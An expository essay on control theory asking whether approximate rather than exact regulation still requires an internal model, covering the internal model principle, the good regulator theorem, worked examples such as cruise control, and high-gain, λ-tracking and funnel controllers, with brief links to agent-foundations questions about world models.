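# Exact and approximate regulation: does good control still require an internal model when small errors are allowed?

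## Regulation, error and the internal model principle

The internal model principle is a result in control theory, the mathematical study of how to make a system behave as intended by measuring its behavior and responding to it. The principle applies to controllers that drive their error to exactly zero, even after the system they control changes slightly. According to the principle, every such controller contains a copy of the process that generates the signals it must follow or cancel. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved this for linear systems in the mid-1970s, and control theorists have since proved versions for wider classes of system.

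The principle interests people well outside engineering because it lets them infer what a system contains from what it achieves. Biologists use it to study how organisms, including bacteria, keep their internal conditions steady, and some AI researchers would like to apply it, or something like it, to trained agents. But the errors of real controllers and trained agents are at best small rather than zero, and it isn't obvious how much of the inference still holds in that case.

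### Feedback control

A car's cruise control is a convenient example. Caltech's *Cruise control* dates its commercial introduction to 1958, as an option on the Chrysler Imperial. The device measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and gives the engine more or less fuel accordingly. This is harder than fixing the throttle in one position mostly because the slope of the road changes, which Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, name as the main disturbance.

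Control theorists call the system under control the *plant*. Here the plant is the car, and the device that sets the throttle is the *controller*. The set speed is the *reference*, and the *regulation error* is the difference between the reference and the actual speed. References and disturbances come from outside the loop of measuring and correcting. Theorists group their sources together as the *exosystem*, a process that runs on its own, unaffected by the plant or controller. The exosystem need not exist as a separate physical object, and Wonham himself has called it a "convenient fiction", as Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. For a constant set speed on a constant slope, the exosystem is a process whose state never changes. For a road that rises and falls in a regular wave, it is an oscillator.

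A set of course slides, *Feedback Principles*, gives the motion of the car as

$$m\,\dot y = u - \delta y - mg\sin\theta,$$

where $y$ is the speed, $u$ the force from the engine, $m$ the mass, $\delta$ the drag per unit of speed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\theta$ the slope. The simplest controller makes the force proportional to the error: $u = k_p e$, with $e = r - y$ and $r$ the set speed. The factor $k_p$ is the *gain*. High gain means a large corrective action in answer to a small error.

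Some made-up but reasonable numbers show what this controller can and can't do. Let the drag be 20 newtons for each metre per second, the set speed 30 m/s, and let the hill pull the car back with 400 newtons. Holding 30 m/s then takes 1,000 newtons from the engine. But a proportional controller produces force only in response to an error, so the car has to settle somewhere below 30. With a gain of 480 newtons per m/s it settles at 28 m/s, where the error of 2 m/s yields 960 newtons and drag plus hill come to the same 960. A gain of 1,980 cuts the error to 0.5 m/s. In general the remaining error is

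$$e = \frac{\delta r + mg\sin\theta}{k_p + \delta},$$

which shrinks as the gain grows and is never zero for any finite gain. (A real engine also has a maximum force and responds with a delay, so nobody can raise the gain forever.)

*Integral action* removes the remaining error. The controller adds a second term, proportional to the error accumulated over time:

$$u = k_p e + k_i \int e\,dt.$$

While any error persists, the integral keeps changing, and so does the force. The car can therefore settle only where the error is zero. There the proportional term is zero and the integral term stays at 1,000 newtons. If the driver picks up passengers, gravity pulls the car back down the hill with more force. The car slows for a while, and the integral term rises until it balances the extra force. Caltech's page plots this for cars whose masses differ by a factor of 3, and the final speed does not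 depend on the mass.

With zero error at its input, an integrator holds its current value indefinitely. The exosystem's state in this example is also constant, so the integrator can generate the exosystem's signal by itself. In control theory, "internal model" means only this, so the integrator qualifies even though it represents nothing about engines, roads or drivers.

### Three grades of regulation

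The two cruise controllers differ in how small the error eventually becomes, and this is how Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, classify regulators. Their criterion is

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} |e(t)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the size of error that the system keeps returning to, or close to, no matter how long we wait. Early errors, such as the dip in speed when the car reaches the hill, don't affect it.

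- *Approximate regulation* means that the bound holds for some $\varepsilon$, the tolerance, which may or may not be small.
- *Exact regulation* means that it holds with $\varepsilon = 0$, so that the error tends to zero. Bin and colleagues, like most control theorists, call this asymptotic regulation.
- *Practical regulation* means that the designer can obtain any positive $\varepsilon$, however small, by tuning the controller.

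The car with a gain of 480 achieves approximate regulation with a tolerance of 2 m/s. The equation above sets no limit on the gain, so the proportional design as a whole achieves practical regulation. The design with integral action achieves exact regulation.

Practical regulation is easy to confuse with exact regulation because both can bring the error below any given tolerance. In practical regulation, the designer picks a gain to meet a tolerance that has already been set, and some error remains whatever the gain. In exact regulation, a single controller with fixed settings meets every tolerance after enough time.

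Most people are content with an ordinary on/off thermostat, although it too falls short of exact regulation. It switches the heater on below one temperature and off above another, and leaves it unchanged in between. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, writes that the room's temperature typically cycles within bounds for as long as the device runs. He attributes the failure to settle to the missing integrator.

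### The principle and its origin

The integrator in the car is a special case of a general principle. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, asked what a linear regulator needs for the loop to stay stable and regulation to persist when the system's parameters change slightly, a property they called structural stability. They found that the controller must receive feedback of the variable it regulates, and that the feedback loop must include a model of the dynamic structure of the reference and disturbance signals. This model is an integrator for constant signals and an oscillator of the right frequency for a sinusoid. If there are several variables to regulate, the loop needs several copies of the model. Wonham and Francis (1976) followed with *The internal model principle of control theory*.

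The requirement of structural stability limits the principle to controllers whose zero error doesn't depend on an exact advance calculation. Suppose an engineer calculates that the hill needs 1,000 newtons and builds that figure into the proportional controller as a fixed extra force. The error is then exactly zero, without an integrator. But if the car's mass increases by a quarter, so that the hill pulls with 500 newtons instead of 400, an error of 0.2 m/s appears and stays.

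The changes here are to the plant, while the exosystem's dynamics stay the same. Bin and colleagues note that control theorists call the problem adaptive regulation when those dynamics change as well. This fits the fact that the internal model copies the exosystem and not the plant. An engineer does need to know something about the car to choose gains that keep the loop stable, but, as Ruffini stresses, the principle requires no model of the plant inside the controller beyond what is needed to stabilise it.

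Wonham later explained informally, in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), that error feedback alone can reduce the final error, but only with high *loop gain*, the factor by which a signal grows in one trip round the feedback loop. Adding a model of the reference generator brings the final error to exactly zero with only moderate average loop gain, for any reasonable change in the parameters, but it makes the controller more complicated. An engineer can therefore get a small error without an internal model by using high loop gain.

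### The good regulator theorem

The internal model principle is often presented alongside a more famous claim, which Conant and Ashby (1970) made in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, five years before Francis and Wonham's paper. In their quite different setting, a system takes a random state $S$, a regulator responds with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of $Z$, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter, is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest regulator to reach this minimum always takes the same action in the same state, so its behaviour is a mapping from $S$ to $R$. They consider this regulator a model of the system because its actions are the images of the system's states under the mapping. They accept that other regulators may do equally well without being models,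 but call those unnecessarily complex.

Conant and Ashby's result is a good deal weaker than the title of their paper suggests. The post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the mapping may be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state can qualify. It also gives Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350 °F, which has very low outcome entropy but is useless. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that Conant and Ashby did not strictly prove what they claimed, and add that Artificial Life has produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

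The internal model principle is more precise than Conant and Ashby's result. Conant and Ashby's model is a rule for choosing actions, and it covers the whole regulated system. Francis and Wonham's model is a dynamical system that runs forward in time and produces a signal, and it copies only the exosystem.

Conant and Ashby also differed from Francis and Wonham on error feedback. They called it a "primitive and demonstrably inferior" method because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond to it. They contrasted a cow whose brain starts generating heat only after its blood has cooled with one whose skin senses the cold air first. Francis and Wonham's regulators use error feedback and still reach zero error. The two views are compatible because exact regulation requires the error to vanish only in the long run, so errors can still occur at first.

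Both theorems assume perfect performance. Conant and Ashby require the entropy to be at its minimum. A regulator that comes close to the minimum might still sometimes choose at random between a better action and a slightly worse one, in which case there is no mapping from states to actions.

### Selection theorems

The good regulator theorem also appears on a list of "selection theorems", as Wentworth (2021) called them in *Selection Theorems*. Wentworth works on agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that tries to define mathematically what an agent is. A selection theorem is a result about the internal structure of the agents that some process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning system, or competition for profit. The theorem needn't describe the process, and may show only that every agent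 with a certain level of performance has a certain component, or behaves as though it had.

The component that many people who study AI would most like to derive is a *world model*, a representation of how the environment works that can be used to predict the results of actions. Anybody can measure how well a trained system performs, but its internal workings are spread over a very large number of parameters that nobody designed by hand. If a theorem proved that the system contains a world model, researchers would know that there is one to find, and perhaps what form it takes. A world model would also let an agent plan by trying out actions internally before taking any, and one of Wentworth's open questions is whether agents search inside a world model or directly in the world. He expects that good enough selection theorems would go most of the way towards solving the hardest parts of alignment,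 the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. But those theorems mostly don't exist yet, and he says the existing ones have assumptions that don't quite fit real agents.

The internal model principle may help answer whether good control requires an internal model, because it draws conclusions about a controller's structure from its performance. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post from the Dovetail research fellowship, grew out of this question. However, "model" may not mean the same thing in control theory as in other disciplines. Baltieri and colleagues consider it unclear whether internal models in both senses are the same kind of mathematical object, and an integrator that holds a number constant differs greatly from a representation that predicts the effects of actions.

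The other difficulty is the premise that the error is exactly zero. Sensors have noise, motors have limits, and a trained AI system has a record of good but imperfect performance on a finite number of tests, so none of them satisfies this premise. While the error is exactly zero, the controller receives no signal from outside and must produce the right action unaided. The argument depends on this, so it does not carry over to a very small error, which is still a signal. In the car with a gain of 1,980 and no integrator, the controller uses the remaining error of 0.5 m/s to produce the 990 newtons that keep the car moving.

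One response is to allow a tolerance and use a weaker definition of "model". Virgo and colleagues count a thermostat as a good regulator if it keeps the room between 19 °C and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. Ruffini treats a regulator as containing a model when the shortest possible description of the world is shorter given knowledge of the regulator. By that standard, the on/off thermostat contains a model. Neither result shows that the controller must contain a copy of the exosystem.

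The question is still open at this point for the stronger sense of the word. Suppose we know only that a controller's error eventually stays below some $\varepsilon > 0$. The controller might have to contain an approximate copy of the exosystem, whose quality depends on $\varepsilon$, or it might need no such copy. The answer might also depend on other facts about the controller, such as its available gain.

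## Why zero error forces a model into the controller

The effect of allowing small errors depends on how the proof of the internal model principle uses zero error. For linear systems, whose responses add together and scale with their causes, the core of the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The proof assumes zero error, a stable loop, a controller that responds only to the error, and structural stability, which means that regulation survives small changes in the plant.

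### The argument in equations

Write $w$ for the state of the exosystem, $x$ for the state of the plant and $z$ for the state of the controller. A linear regulation problem has the form

$$\dot w = A_w w,\qquad \dot x = Ax + Bu + Dw,\qquad e = Mx + Nw,$$

and the controller has the form

$$\dot z = Fz + Ge,\qquad u = Hz + Ke.$$

The capital letters are fixed matrices. $D$ describes how disturbances act on the plant, and $N$ how the reference enters the error. The error $e$ is the controller's only input, so $F$ alone determines how the controller's state changes when the error is zero.

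The proof first uses stability. In a stable loop, the effects of the starting state fade, so in the long run the states of the plant and controller depend only on the exosystem. Isidori and Marconi (2008), in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, show that a stable linear system with a sinusoidal input has a single steady-state response, which every trajectory approaches. In the loop above, $x$, $z$ and the input $u$ approach $Xw$, $Zw$ and $Uw$ for some fixed matrices $X$, $Z$ and $U$. The exosystem's signals here persist, as constants and sinusoids do. The controller needs no model of a signal that dies out by itself, so Laakkonen (2022), in *A fractional representation approach to the robust regulation problem*, requires a copy only of the reference signals' "unstable dynamics", a term that covers signals that never fade.

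Next comes zero error. In a real loop the error may never be exactly zero at any moment. But Isidori and Marconi prove that, in a loop whose motions stay bounded, the error tends to zero if and only if it is exactly zero on the whole set of states that the loop approaches in the long run. So we can set $e = 0$ in the steady state. For the plant this gives

$$XA_w = AX + BU + D,\qquad 0 = MX + N.$$

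Control theorists call these the *regulator equations*. $Xw$ is the motion of the plant on which the error is zero, and $Uw$ is the input that keeps the plant on it. For the car on the hill, $Uw$ is the constant force of 1,000 newtons. The equations don't involve the controller's design. If they have no solution, no controller can achieve exact regulation.

For the controller, the terms $Ge$ and $Ke$ vanish, which leaves

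$$ZA_w = FZ,\qquad U = HZ.$$

The internal model comes out of this second pair of equations. Suppose the exosystem can oscillate at frequency $\omega$. In algebraic terms, $A_w$ has an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda = i\omega$, so that $A_w v = \lambda v$. Then

$$F(Zv) = ZA_w v = \lambda\,(Zv).$$

If the required input contains this oscillation, then $Uv = HZv$ isn't zero, so $Zv$ isn't zero either, and $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $F$. The controller can therefore oscillate at $\omega$ with no error driving it. It has to, because the plant still needs the input $Uw$ when the error is zero. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, describe the controller as containing a model of the input that keeps the error at zero.

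The same algebra shows what happens with a tolerance. Let the error settle to $e = Ew$, with $E$ small but not zero. The controller's equations become

$$ZA_w = FZ + GE,\qquad U = HZ + KE.$$

When $E = 0$, the extra terms vanish however large $G$ and $K$ are. When $E$ is small but nonzero, large values of $G$ and $K$ can make these terms as large as we like, and then $F$ need not share any eigenvalue with $A_w$. The controller can even have no state, with $u = Ke$, provided that $KE = U$, as in the proportional cruise controller.

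### What structural stability adds

So far we have assumed that the required input contains the exosystem's signal, which is not always true. Suppose a pump fills or drains a water tank, so that the level obeys $\dot y = u$, and we want the level to stay at 2 metres. Once the level is there, the required input is zero. A proportional controller, $u = k(r - y)$ with $r = 2$, brings the level to exactly 2 metres using only a gain. The integrator that exact regulation needs is in the plant, because a tank accumulates whatever flows into it.

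Now let the tank leak 5% of its contents per minute, and let $k$ be 1 per minute. The level settles about 9.5 cm too low. The pump has to run continuously to make up for the leak, and without an integrator in the controller, only an error can keep it running.

Wonham's version of the principle, which uses only sets and functions, makes two separate claims. The first is that a controller with error feedback and perfect regulation has an internal model. The second doesn't assume error feedback, but derives both it and an internal model from structurally stable perfect regulation. The tank shows that the first claim needs a proviso in the linear setting, because the controller needs to contain only the signals that the plant doesn't already supply. Structural stability removes the proviso, because a plant that supplies a signal may stop doing so after a small change.

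Requiring zero error despite small changes in the plant also determines how many copies of the model the controller needs. Take a plant with $n$ state variables and $p$ errors to bring to zero, and consider a single frequency $\omega$ of the exosystem. Suppose the controller, with no input, can oscillate at $\omega$ in $q$ independent ways. The steady motion has $n + q$ unknown amplitudes, $n$ in the plant and $q$ in the controller, which must satisfy $n$ equations for the plant's motion and $p$ for the errors. A particular plant may have a solution even when $q$ is smaller than $p$, as in the tank without a leak, where $q$ is zero. But if the effect of the disturbance on the plant can change slightly in any direction, the equations must still have a solution after every such change. That requires at least as many unknowns as equations, so $q$ must be at least $p$.

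The paper by Francis and Wonham uses the phrase "suitably reduplicated model" because the controller needs a copy of the model for each quantity it regulates. A greenhouse that has to hold both temperature and humidity steady against the daily cycle needs two oscillators with a period of 24 hours. A single oscillator could drive both the heater and the humidifier, but only with a fixed ratio between their strengths and a fixed delay between them. If the greenhouse changed, it would need a different ratio or delay.

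The converse also holds under some conditions on the plant. Davison (1976), in *The robust control of a servomechanism problem for linear time-invariant multivariable systems*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for a robust controller to exist. In Davison's design, as described in the 2022 review by Bin and colleagues, the error drives a replica of the exosystem, and a second component stabilizes the plant and replica together. The error then goes to zero after any change, however large, that leaves the plant linear and the loop stable. Bin and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper on robustness that the changed loop is still a stable linear system driven by the same exosystem, so its steady motion has the same frequencies as before and the replica can still generate the required input.

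One condition on the plant is that it must not block the signals in question. In the notation above,

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} A - \lambda I & B\\ M & 0\end{pmatrix} = n + p$$

for every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A_w$. If the rank is lower at some frequency, the inputs at that frequency can't correct every error, and no controller can make up for this robustly. The other condition is that the controller must be able to compute the error from its measurements, without relying on plant parameters that may change. A cruise control that measures how fast the wheels turn can hold that rate perfectly, but the car's actual speed will still drift from the set speed as the tyres wear down.

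*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) states that, for systems with several inputs and outputs, a controller that stabilizes the loop achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains the internal model.

### Infinite loop gain

Engineers often reach the same conclusion by looking at one frequency at a time. Feedback scales the error at each frequency by the sensitivity, $S = 1/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the loop gain at that frequency. For the car on a steady hill, the relevant frequency is zero because nothing varies. With a controller gain of 480 and drag of 20, the loop gain is 24 and the sensitivity is 1/25. Without any force from the engine, the car would end up rolling backwards at 20 m/s, an error of 50 m/s. Feedback divides this error by 25, leaving the 2 m/s we found earlier.

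No finite $L$ makes $S$ zero, so exact regulation at a frequency $\omega$ requires infinite loop gain at $\omega$. The gain can be moderate at other frequencies. An integrator, whose gain at frequency $\omega$ is $1/\omega$, has infinite gain at zero frequency. An undamped oscillator has infinite gain at its own frequency, because driving it at that frequency makes its oscillations grow without limit.

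A system's *poles* are the points where its gain becomes infinite, and they correspond to the motions it can sustain without input. The loop gain is the product $L(s) = P(s)C(s)$ of the plant's gain $P$ and the controller's gain $C$, so the pole can come from either of them. *Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking* (González and Antsaklis, 1989) places the internal model in the plant and controller in series when robustness is not required, and in the controller when it is. The leak in the tank moves the plant's pole from 0 to −0.05, which cuts the loop gain at zero frequency from infinity to 20, but it would not move a pole in the controller.

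Some plant poles, however, don't move when the plant's parameters change. The angle of a robot's joint is the integral of its angular velocity, whatever the motor's strength. A proportional controller can therefore bring the joint to a fixed angle with zero error, and small changes in the motor or in viscous friction don't change that. So whether the controller needs a model depends on which changes we allow, and Francis and Wonham state their result for perturbations "of specified types". If a constant load such as gravity acts on the joint, the motor has to push all the time, and the plant's integrator can't supply that push because the load acts before it. González and Antsaklis state more generally that the model has to be present where the outside signals enter the loop.

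### A worked example

Take the plant $\dot y = y + u$ and the reference $r = \sin t$. The plant is unstable, since without control any nonzero $y$ grows exponentially. If the error is zero, then $y = \sin t$, and the required input is

$$u = \dot y - y = \cos t - \sin t.$$

The controller must keep producing this signal while it receives nothing. Let it be

$$C(s) = k + \frac{cs}{s^2+1},\qquad k = 11,\quad c = 10,$$

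or, as differential equations,

$$u = ke + z_1,\qquad \dot z_1 = -z_2 + ce,\qquad \dot z_2 = z_1.$$

When $e = 0$, the controller's state follows $\dot z_1 = -z_2$ and $\dot z_2 = z_1$. The functions $\cos t$ and $\sin t$ satisfy the same two equations, so the controller contains a copy of the process that generates the reference.

*Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (Berger, Hackl and Trenn, 2023) gives a general recipe for such a component. The designer writes down a polynomial $\alpha(s)$ that encodes the differential equation of the reference (here $\alpha(s) = s^2+1$), then chooses a polynomial $\beta(s)$ that has the same degree and leading coefficient as $\alpha$, shares no root with it, and has only roots with negative real parts. The component is $\beta/\alpha$. The controller above fits this recipe because it equals $11\beta/\alpha$ with $\beta(s) = s^2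 + \tfrac{10}{11}s + 1$.

To check stability, we close the loop and collect terms:

$$(s-1)(s^2+1) + 11(s^2+1) + 10s = s^3 + 10s^2 + 11s + 10.$$

The loop is stable if every root of this polynomial has a negative real part. A cubic with positive coefficients meets this condition when the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the last one, and here $10 \times 11 = 110$ exceeds 10. The roots are approximately $-8.89$ and $-0.56 \pm 0.90i$, so the slowest transient shrinks to about 0.4% of its size in ten units of time.

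If the loop starts from rest, the Laplace transform of the error, which turns the differential equations into algebra, is

$$E(s) = \frac{(s-1)(s^2+1)}{s^3+10s^2+11s+10}\cdot\frac{1}{s^2+1} = \frac{s-1}{s^3+10s^2+11s+10}.$$

The factor $1/(s^2+1)$ comes from the reference and would keep the error oscillating forever. The oscillator in the controller puts the same factor into the numerator, and the two cancel. What remains has only the loop's stable roots in its denominator, so the error goes to zero. (With proportional control alone, or with an oscillator tuned to the wrong frequency, nothing cancels the factor and some oscillation remains.)

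Now change the plant to $\dot y = ay + bu$ and leave the controller alone. The polynomial becomes

$$s^3 + (11b - a)s^2 + (1 + 10b)s + (11b - a),$$

which is stable whenever $b > 0$ and $a < 11b$. The cancellation doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$. With $b = 1$, the error therefore goes to zero for every $a$ below 11, although we designed the controller for $a = 1$. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.9$, the required input is about $1.11\cos t - 1.33\sin t$. Nobody has to calculate these numbers in advance. While there is an error, it pushes the oscillator through the term $ce$ and alters its amplitude and phase, and the pushing stops once they are right.

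A controller that contains the model can't regulate the error if the loop is unstable. With $k = 0.5$, the controller still contains the oscillator, but the error grows. In an example from a Purdue University course handout, the error also diverges, because two of its three poles, at $0.1028 \pm 0.6655i$, have positive real parts.

### Zero error without robustness

The fixed extra force in the cruise control example gave zero error without an integrator, but only for a car of the right mass. To see what a tolerance does for an input calculated in advance like this, consider the plant

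$$\dot y = -y + bu + 1,$$

in which the 1 is a constant disturbance and $y$ should be zero. An engineer measures $b$, finds the value $b_0$, and sets the input permanently to $u = -1/b_0$. The output then settles at $1 - b/b_0$. If $b$ is exactly $b_0$, the error is exactly zero, without any feedback.

If $b$ is off by a fraction $\delta$, so that $b = (1+\delta)b_0$, an error of size $\delta$ appears and nothing corrects it. The fixed input is a simple case of what Isidori and Marconi call tracking by dynamic inversion, in which the designer calculates in advance the exact input that produces the desired output. They point out that this requires perfect knowledge of the plant and the signal.

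Imperfect knowledge is enough when some error is allowed. If errors up to 0.05 are acceptable, the fixed input works for every $b$ within 5% of $b_0$. For any positive tolerance $\varepsilon$, regulation by the fixed input is structurally stable, because it works whenever $|\delta| \le \varepsilon$. The range of acceptable plants shrinks with $\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ it contains only the plant with $b = b_0$, so the fixed input can't achieve exact regulation for a range of plants.

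Halving the tolerance this way requires measuring $b$ twice as accurately. The plant also has to be stable by itself. If the equation had $+y$ in place of $-y$, the smallest disturbance would grow exponentially, and a fixed input could not stop it. González and Antsaklis allow controllers without feedback only for stable plants with no uncertainty, and a tolerance relaxes only the condition on uncertainty.

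### Is a stored constant a model?

One could object that the stored number $-1/b_0$ is already a trivial internal model, because the disturbance is constant and a stored number generates a constant signal by itself. The algebra partly supports this. If we treat the stored number as a controller state with $\dot z = 0$ and $u = z$, then $F = 0$. For a constant disturbance, $A_w = 0$ too, so the condition $ZA_w = FZ$ holds.

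But $G$ is also zero, so the error has no effect on the stored number. An accidental change to the number is never corrected, so the loop with this state included doesn't count as stable. The internal model that the principle requires is inside the feedback loop. In the linear regulator that Bin and colleagues describe (2021), the error must be able to bring the internal model to any of its states. An integrator can therefore settle at whatever constant the plant needs, while the stored number is right for only one value of $b$.

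The objection is stronger when the disturbance varies. A controller that measures neither a sinusoidal disturbance nor the error must generate a sinusoid of nearly the right frequency to cancel it, which requires an oscillator, or a clock and a recording. This kind of calibrated response uses no feedback, but the controller still generates the signal internally. A controller that measures the disturbance directly need not generate the signal itself. Some heating systems, for example, use a fixed rule to set the radiator water temperature from an outdoor thermometer reading. How well such a system works depends on how well the rule fits the house.

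González and Antsaklis use "internal model" in a broader sense. They show that even without a robustness requirement, the mapping from the regulated variable to the plant's output always contains a model of the exosystem, although this mapping need not appear explicitly in the loop. By that standard, the leak-free tank with its proportional controller contains a model. But the model is a property of the tank and controller together, so finding it does not show what the controller itself contains.

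The proportional cruise controller has no state, so it shows better than the fixed input that the error can be small without any stored signal.

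## How strong feedback keeps the error small without a model

The proportional cruise controller computes its force from the error alone. On a hill of constant slope this force is constant, but the same mechanism works for signals that vary.

### The error carries the signal

Take the plant $\dot y = y + u$ and the reference $r = \sin t$ again, this time without the oscillator in the controller. With $u = ke$ and $e = r - y$, the error obeys

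$$\dot e = -(k-1)\,e + (\cos t - \sin t).$$

(Many papers on control define the error as $y - r$ and write $u = -ke$, which is the same controller.) The term in brackets is the input that the plant needs for zero error, as we found in the worked example. It keeps pushing the error away from zero, while feedback pulls the error back at the rate $k - 1$. For any $k$ above 1, the error settles into an oscillation of amplitude

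$$\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{(k-1)^2+1}}.$$

The required input has amplitude $\sqrt2$, about 1.414. The last column below gives the amplitude of the difference between $ke$ and the required input, as a percentage of $\sqrt2$.

| Gain $k$ | Amplitude of $e$ | Amplitude of $ke$ | Difference from the required input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.141 | 1.548 | 14% |
| 101 | 0.0141 | 1.428 | 1.4% |
| 1001 | 0.00141 | 1.416 | 0.14% |

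As the gain grows, the error shrinks, but the error times the gain approaches the required input. The error is a small, slightly delayed copy of that input, so the controller only amplifies a sinusoid that the exosystem generates.

The proportional controller and the controller with the oscillator are hard to tell apart while they receive the error signal. At a gain of 101, the proportional controller's output is within 1.4% of the signal that a perfect internal model would generate, so a recording of the output is poor evidence of an internal model. If someone disconnects the error signal, so that the input stays at zero, the controller with the oscillator keeps producing a sinusoid, while the proportional controller produces nothing.

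A relay isn't tuned to a particular frequency. If the reference changes to $\sin 2t$, a gain of 101 keeps the error amplitude at 0.022 without retuning. The controller from the worked example, whose oscillator has the wrong frequency for this reference, has an error amplitude of 0.203, hardly better than the 0.219 of a proportional controller with the same $k = 11$.

Strong feedback also works for references that aren't sinusoids. If the reference stays between −1 and 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1, the push on the error, $\dot r - r$, is at most 2 in size, so the error ends up no larger than $2/(k-1)$. With a gain of 201, the error ends up within 0.01 for every such reference, whether it is a recorded hand movement or the output of a chaotic system.

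### Letting the gain adjust itself

A designer who doesn't know the plant's coefficients can't calculate how much gain is enough. For $\dot y = ay + bu$ with positive $b$, the feedback $u = -ky$ stabilises the plant only if the gain $k$ exceeds $a/b$. *Funnel control*, a survey by Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), describes how control theorists solved this problem in the 1980s by letting the gain grow as long as an error remains. To bring $y$ to zero, they used the rule $\dot k = y^2$. Once $k$ passes the threshold, $y$ decays so quickly that $k$ levels off at a finite value.

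A disturbance that doesn't fade can defeat this rule. In the survey's example, the plant is $\dot y = u + d$, and the disturbance $d$ approaches 3. From a certain starting point the solution is

$$y = (1+t)^{-1/3},\qquad k = 3\left((1+t)^{1/3} - 1\right).$$

At $t = 999$ the output is 0.1 and the gain is 27. At $t = 999{,}999$ the output is 0.01 and the gain is 297. The output goes to zero, but the gain goes to infinity. The controller must keep supplying 3 units of input to cancel the disturbance, and it can produce them only by multiplying the output by the gain, so the gain has to grow as fast as the output shrinks.

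*λ-tracking* avoids the runaway gain by accepting an error of up to $\lambda$. The gain rises only while the error is larger than that:

$$u = ke,\qquad \dot k = |e|\,\max(|e| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

For every bounded disturbance and every bounded reference with a bounded rate of change, the error approaches the band from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$, and the gain settles at a finite value. Write $q = \max(|e|-\lambda, 0)$ for the distance from the band, and let $D$ be a bound on how hard the reference and disturbance together push the error. The gain changes only when $|e| > \lambda$, and then $D$ is less than $D|e|/\lambda$. Using this, Berger and colleagues derive an inequality that amounts to

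$$q(t)^2 \le q(0)^2 - b\,(k^2 - k_0^2) + 2\left(a + \frac{D}{\lambda}\right)(k - k_0),$$

where $k_0$ is the initial gain. If $k$ grew without limit, the term $-bk^2$ would eventually make the right-hand side negative, which is impossible because the left-hand side is a square. So $k$ stays bounded.

For our plant and the reference $\sin t$, starting with zero error and zero gain, the inequality gives $k \le 2(1 + \sqrt2/\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the gain never exceeds 285. A fixed gain of about 142 would have been enough, but the λ-tracking controller didn't need the plant's coefficients. The tolerance is in the denominator, so the argument gives no bound for $\lambda = 0$. The example with the disturbance of 3 shows that the gain can then grow without bound.

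A λ-tracking controller has a state, the number $k$, which determines how strongly the controller reacts to the error. This state is not an internal model, because the output $ke$ is zero whenever the error $e$ is zero, whatever the value of $k$. The controller therefore can't produce the required input without an error.

The method extends well beyond this simple plant. *A nonlinear universal servomechanism* (Ryan, 1994) applies it to uncertain plants whose actuators have hysteresis or a dead zone, a range of inputs to which the plant doesn't respond. *Systems of controlled functional differential equations and adaptive tracking* (Ilchmann, Ryan and Sangwin, 2002) develops an approximate tracking controller for plants whose motion may depend on their past as well as their present state.

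### Funnel control

In λ-tracking the gain never comes down again, and nothing limits the error before it reaches the band. *Funnel control*, which dates from 2002, removes both drawbacks. The designer chooses a positive function $\varphi(t)$, and the error at time $t$ must stay below $1/\varphi(t)$. Plotted against time, this boundary usually looks like a funnel. For example, $\varphi(t) = \min(t/T, 1)/\varepsilon$ puts no limit on the initial error, narrows to $\varepsilon$ by time $T$ and stays there. The controller is

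$$u = ke,\qquad k = \frac{\varphi}{1 - (\varphi e)^2}.$$

With a constant boundary of 0.1, the gain is 10 when the error is zero, about 13 when the error is 0.05, 53 at 0.09 and 503 at 0.099. The gain grows without limit as the error approaches the boundary, while everything that pushes the error outward is bounded, so the error turns back before reaching it. When the error shrinks, the gain falls. Berger and colleagues state a theorem that the error stays at least a fixed relative distance from the boundary and that the input stays bounded.

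Like a proportional controller with a fixed gain, this one has no state. Its input to the plant is

$$u = \frac{\varphi e}{1-(\varphi e)^2},$$

which depends only on $\varphi e$, the ratio of the error to the boundary. In our sinusoidal example, $u$ has to reach about $\sqrt2$, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.71. So the error peaks near 0.07 if the boundary is 0.1, and near 0.007 if the boundary is 0.01. In their paper on combining funnel control with internal models, Berger and colleagues count it as a weakness of plain funnel control that the error often stays close to the boundary, which keeps the gain fairly large.

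### What the designer has to know

These methods require only a little knowledge of the plant, including its *relative degree*, the number of times one has to differentiate the output before the input appears. It is 1 for the speed of a car, because the engine's force directly affects the acceleration, and 2 for the car's position. The simple formulas above are for a relative degree of 1. For the plant $\ddot y = u$, whose relative degree is 2, proportional feedback makes $y$ oscillate forever, and more gain only makes it oscillate faster. The standard funnel controller for higher relative degrees therefore also uses derivatives of the output.

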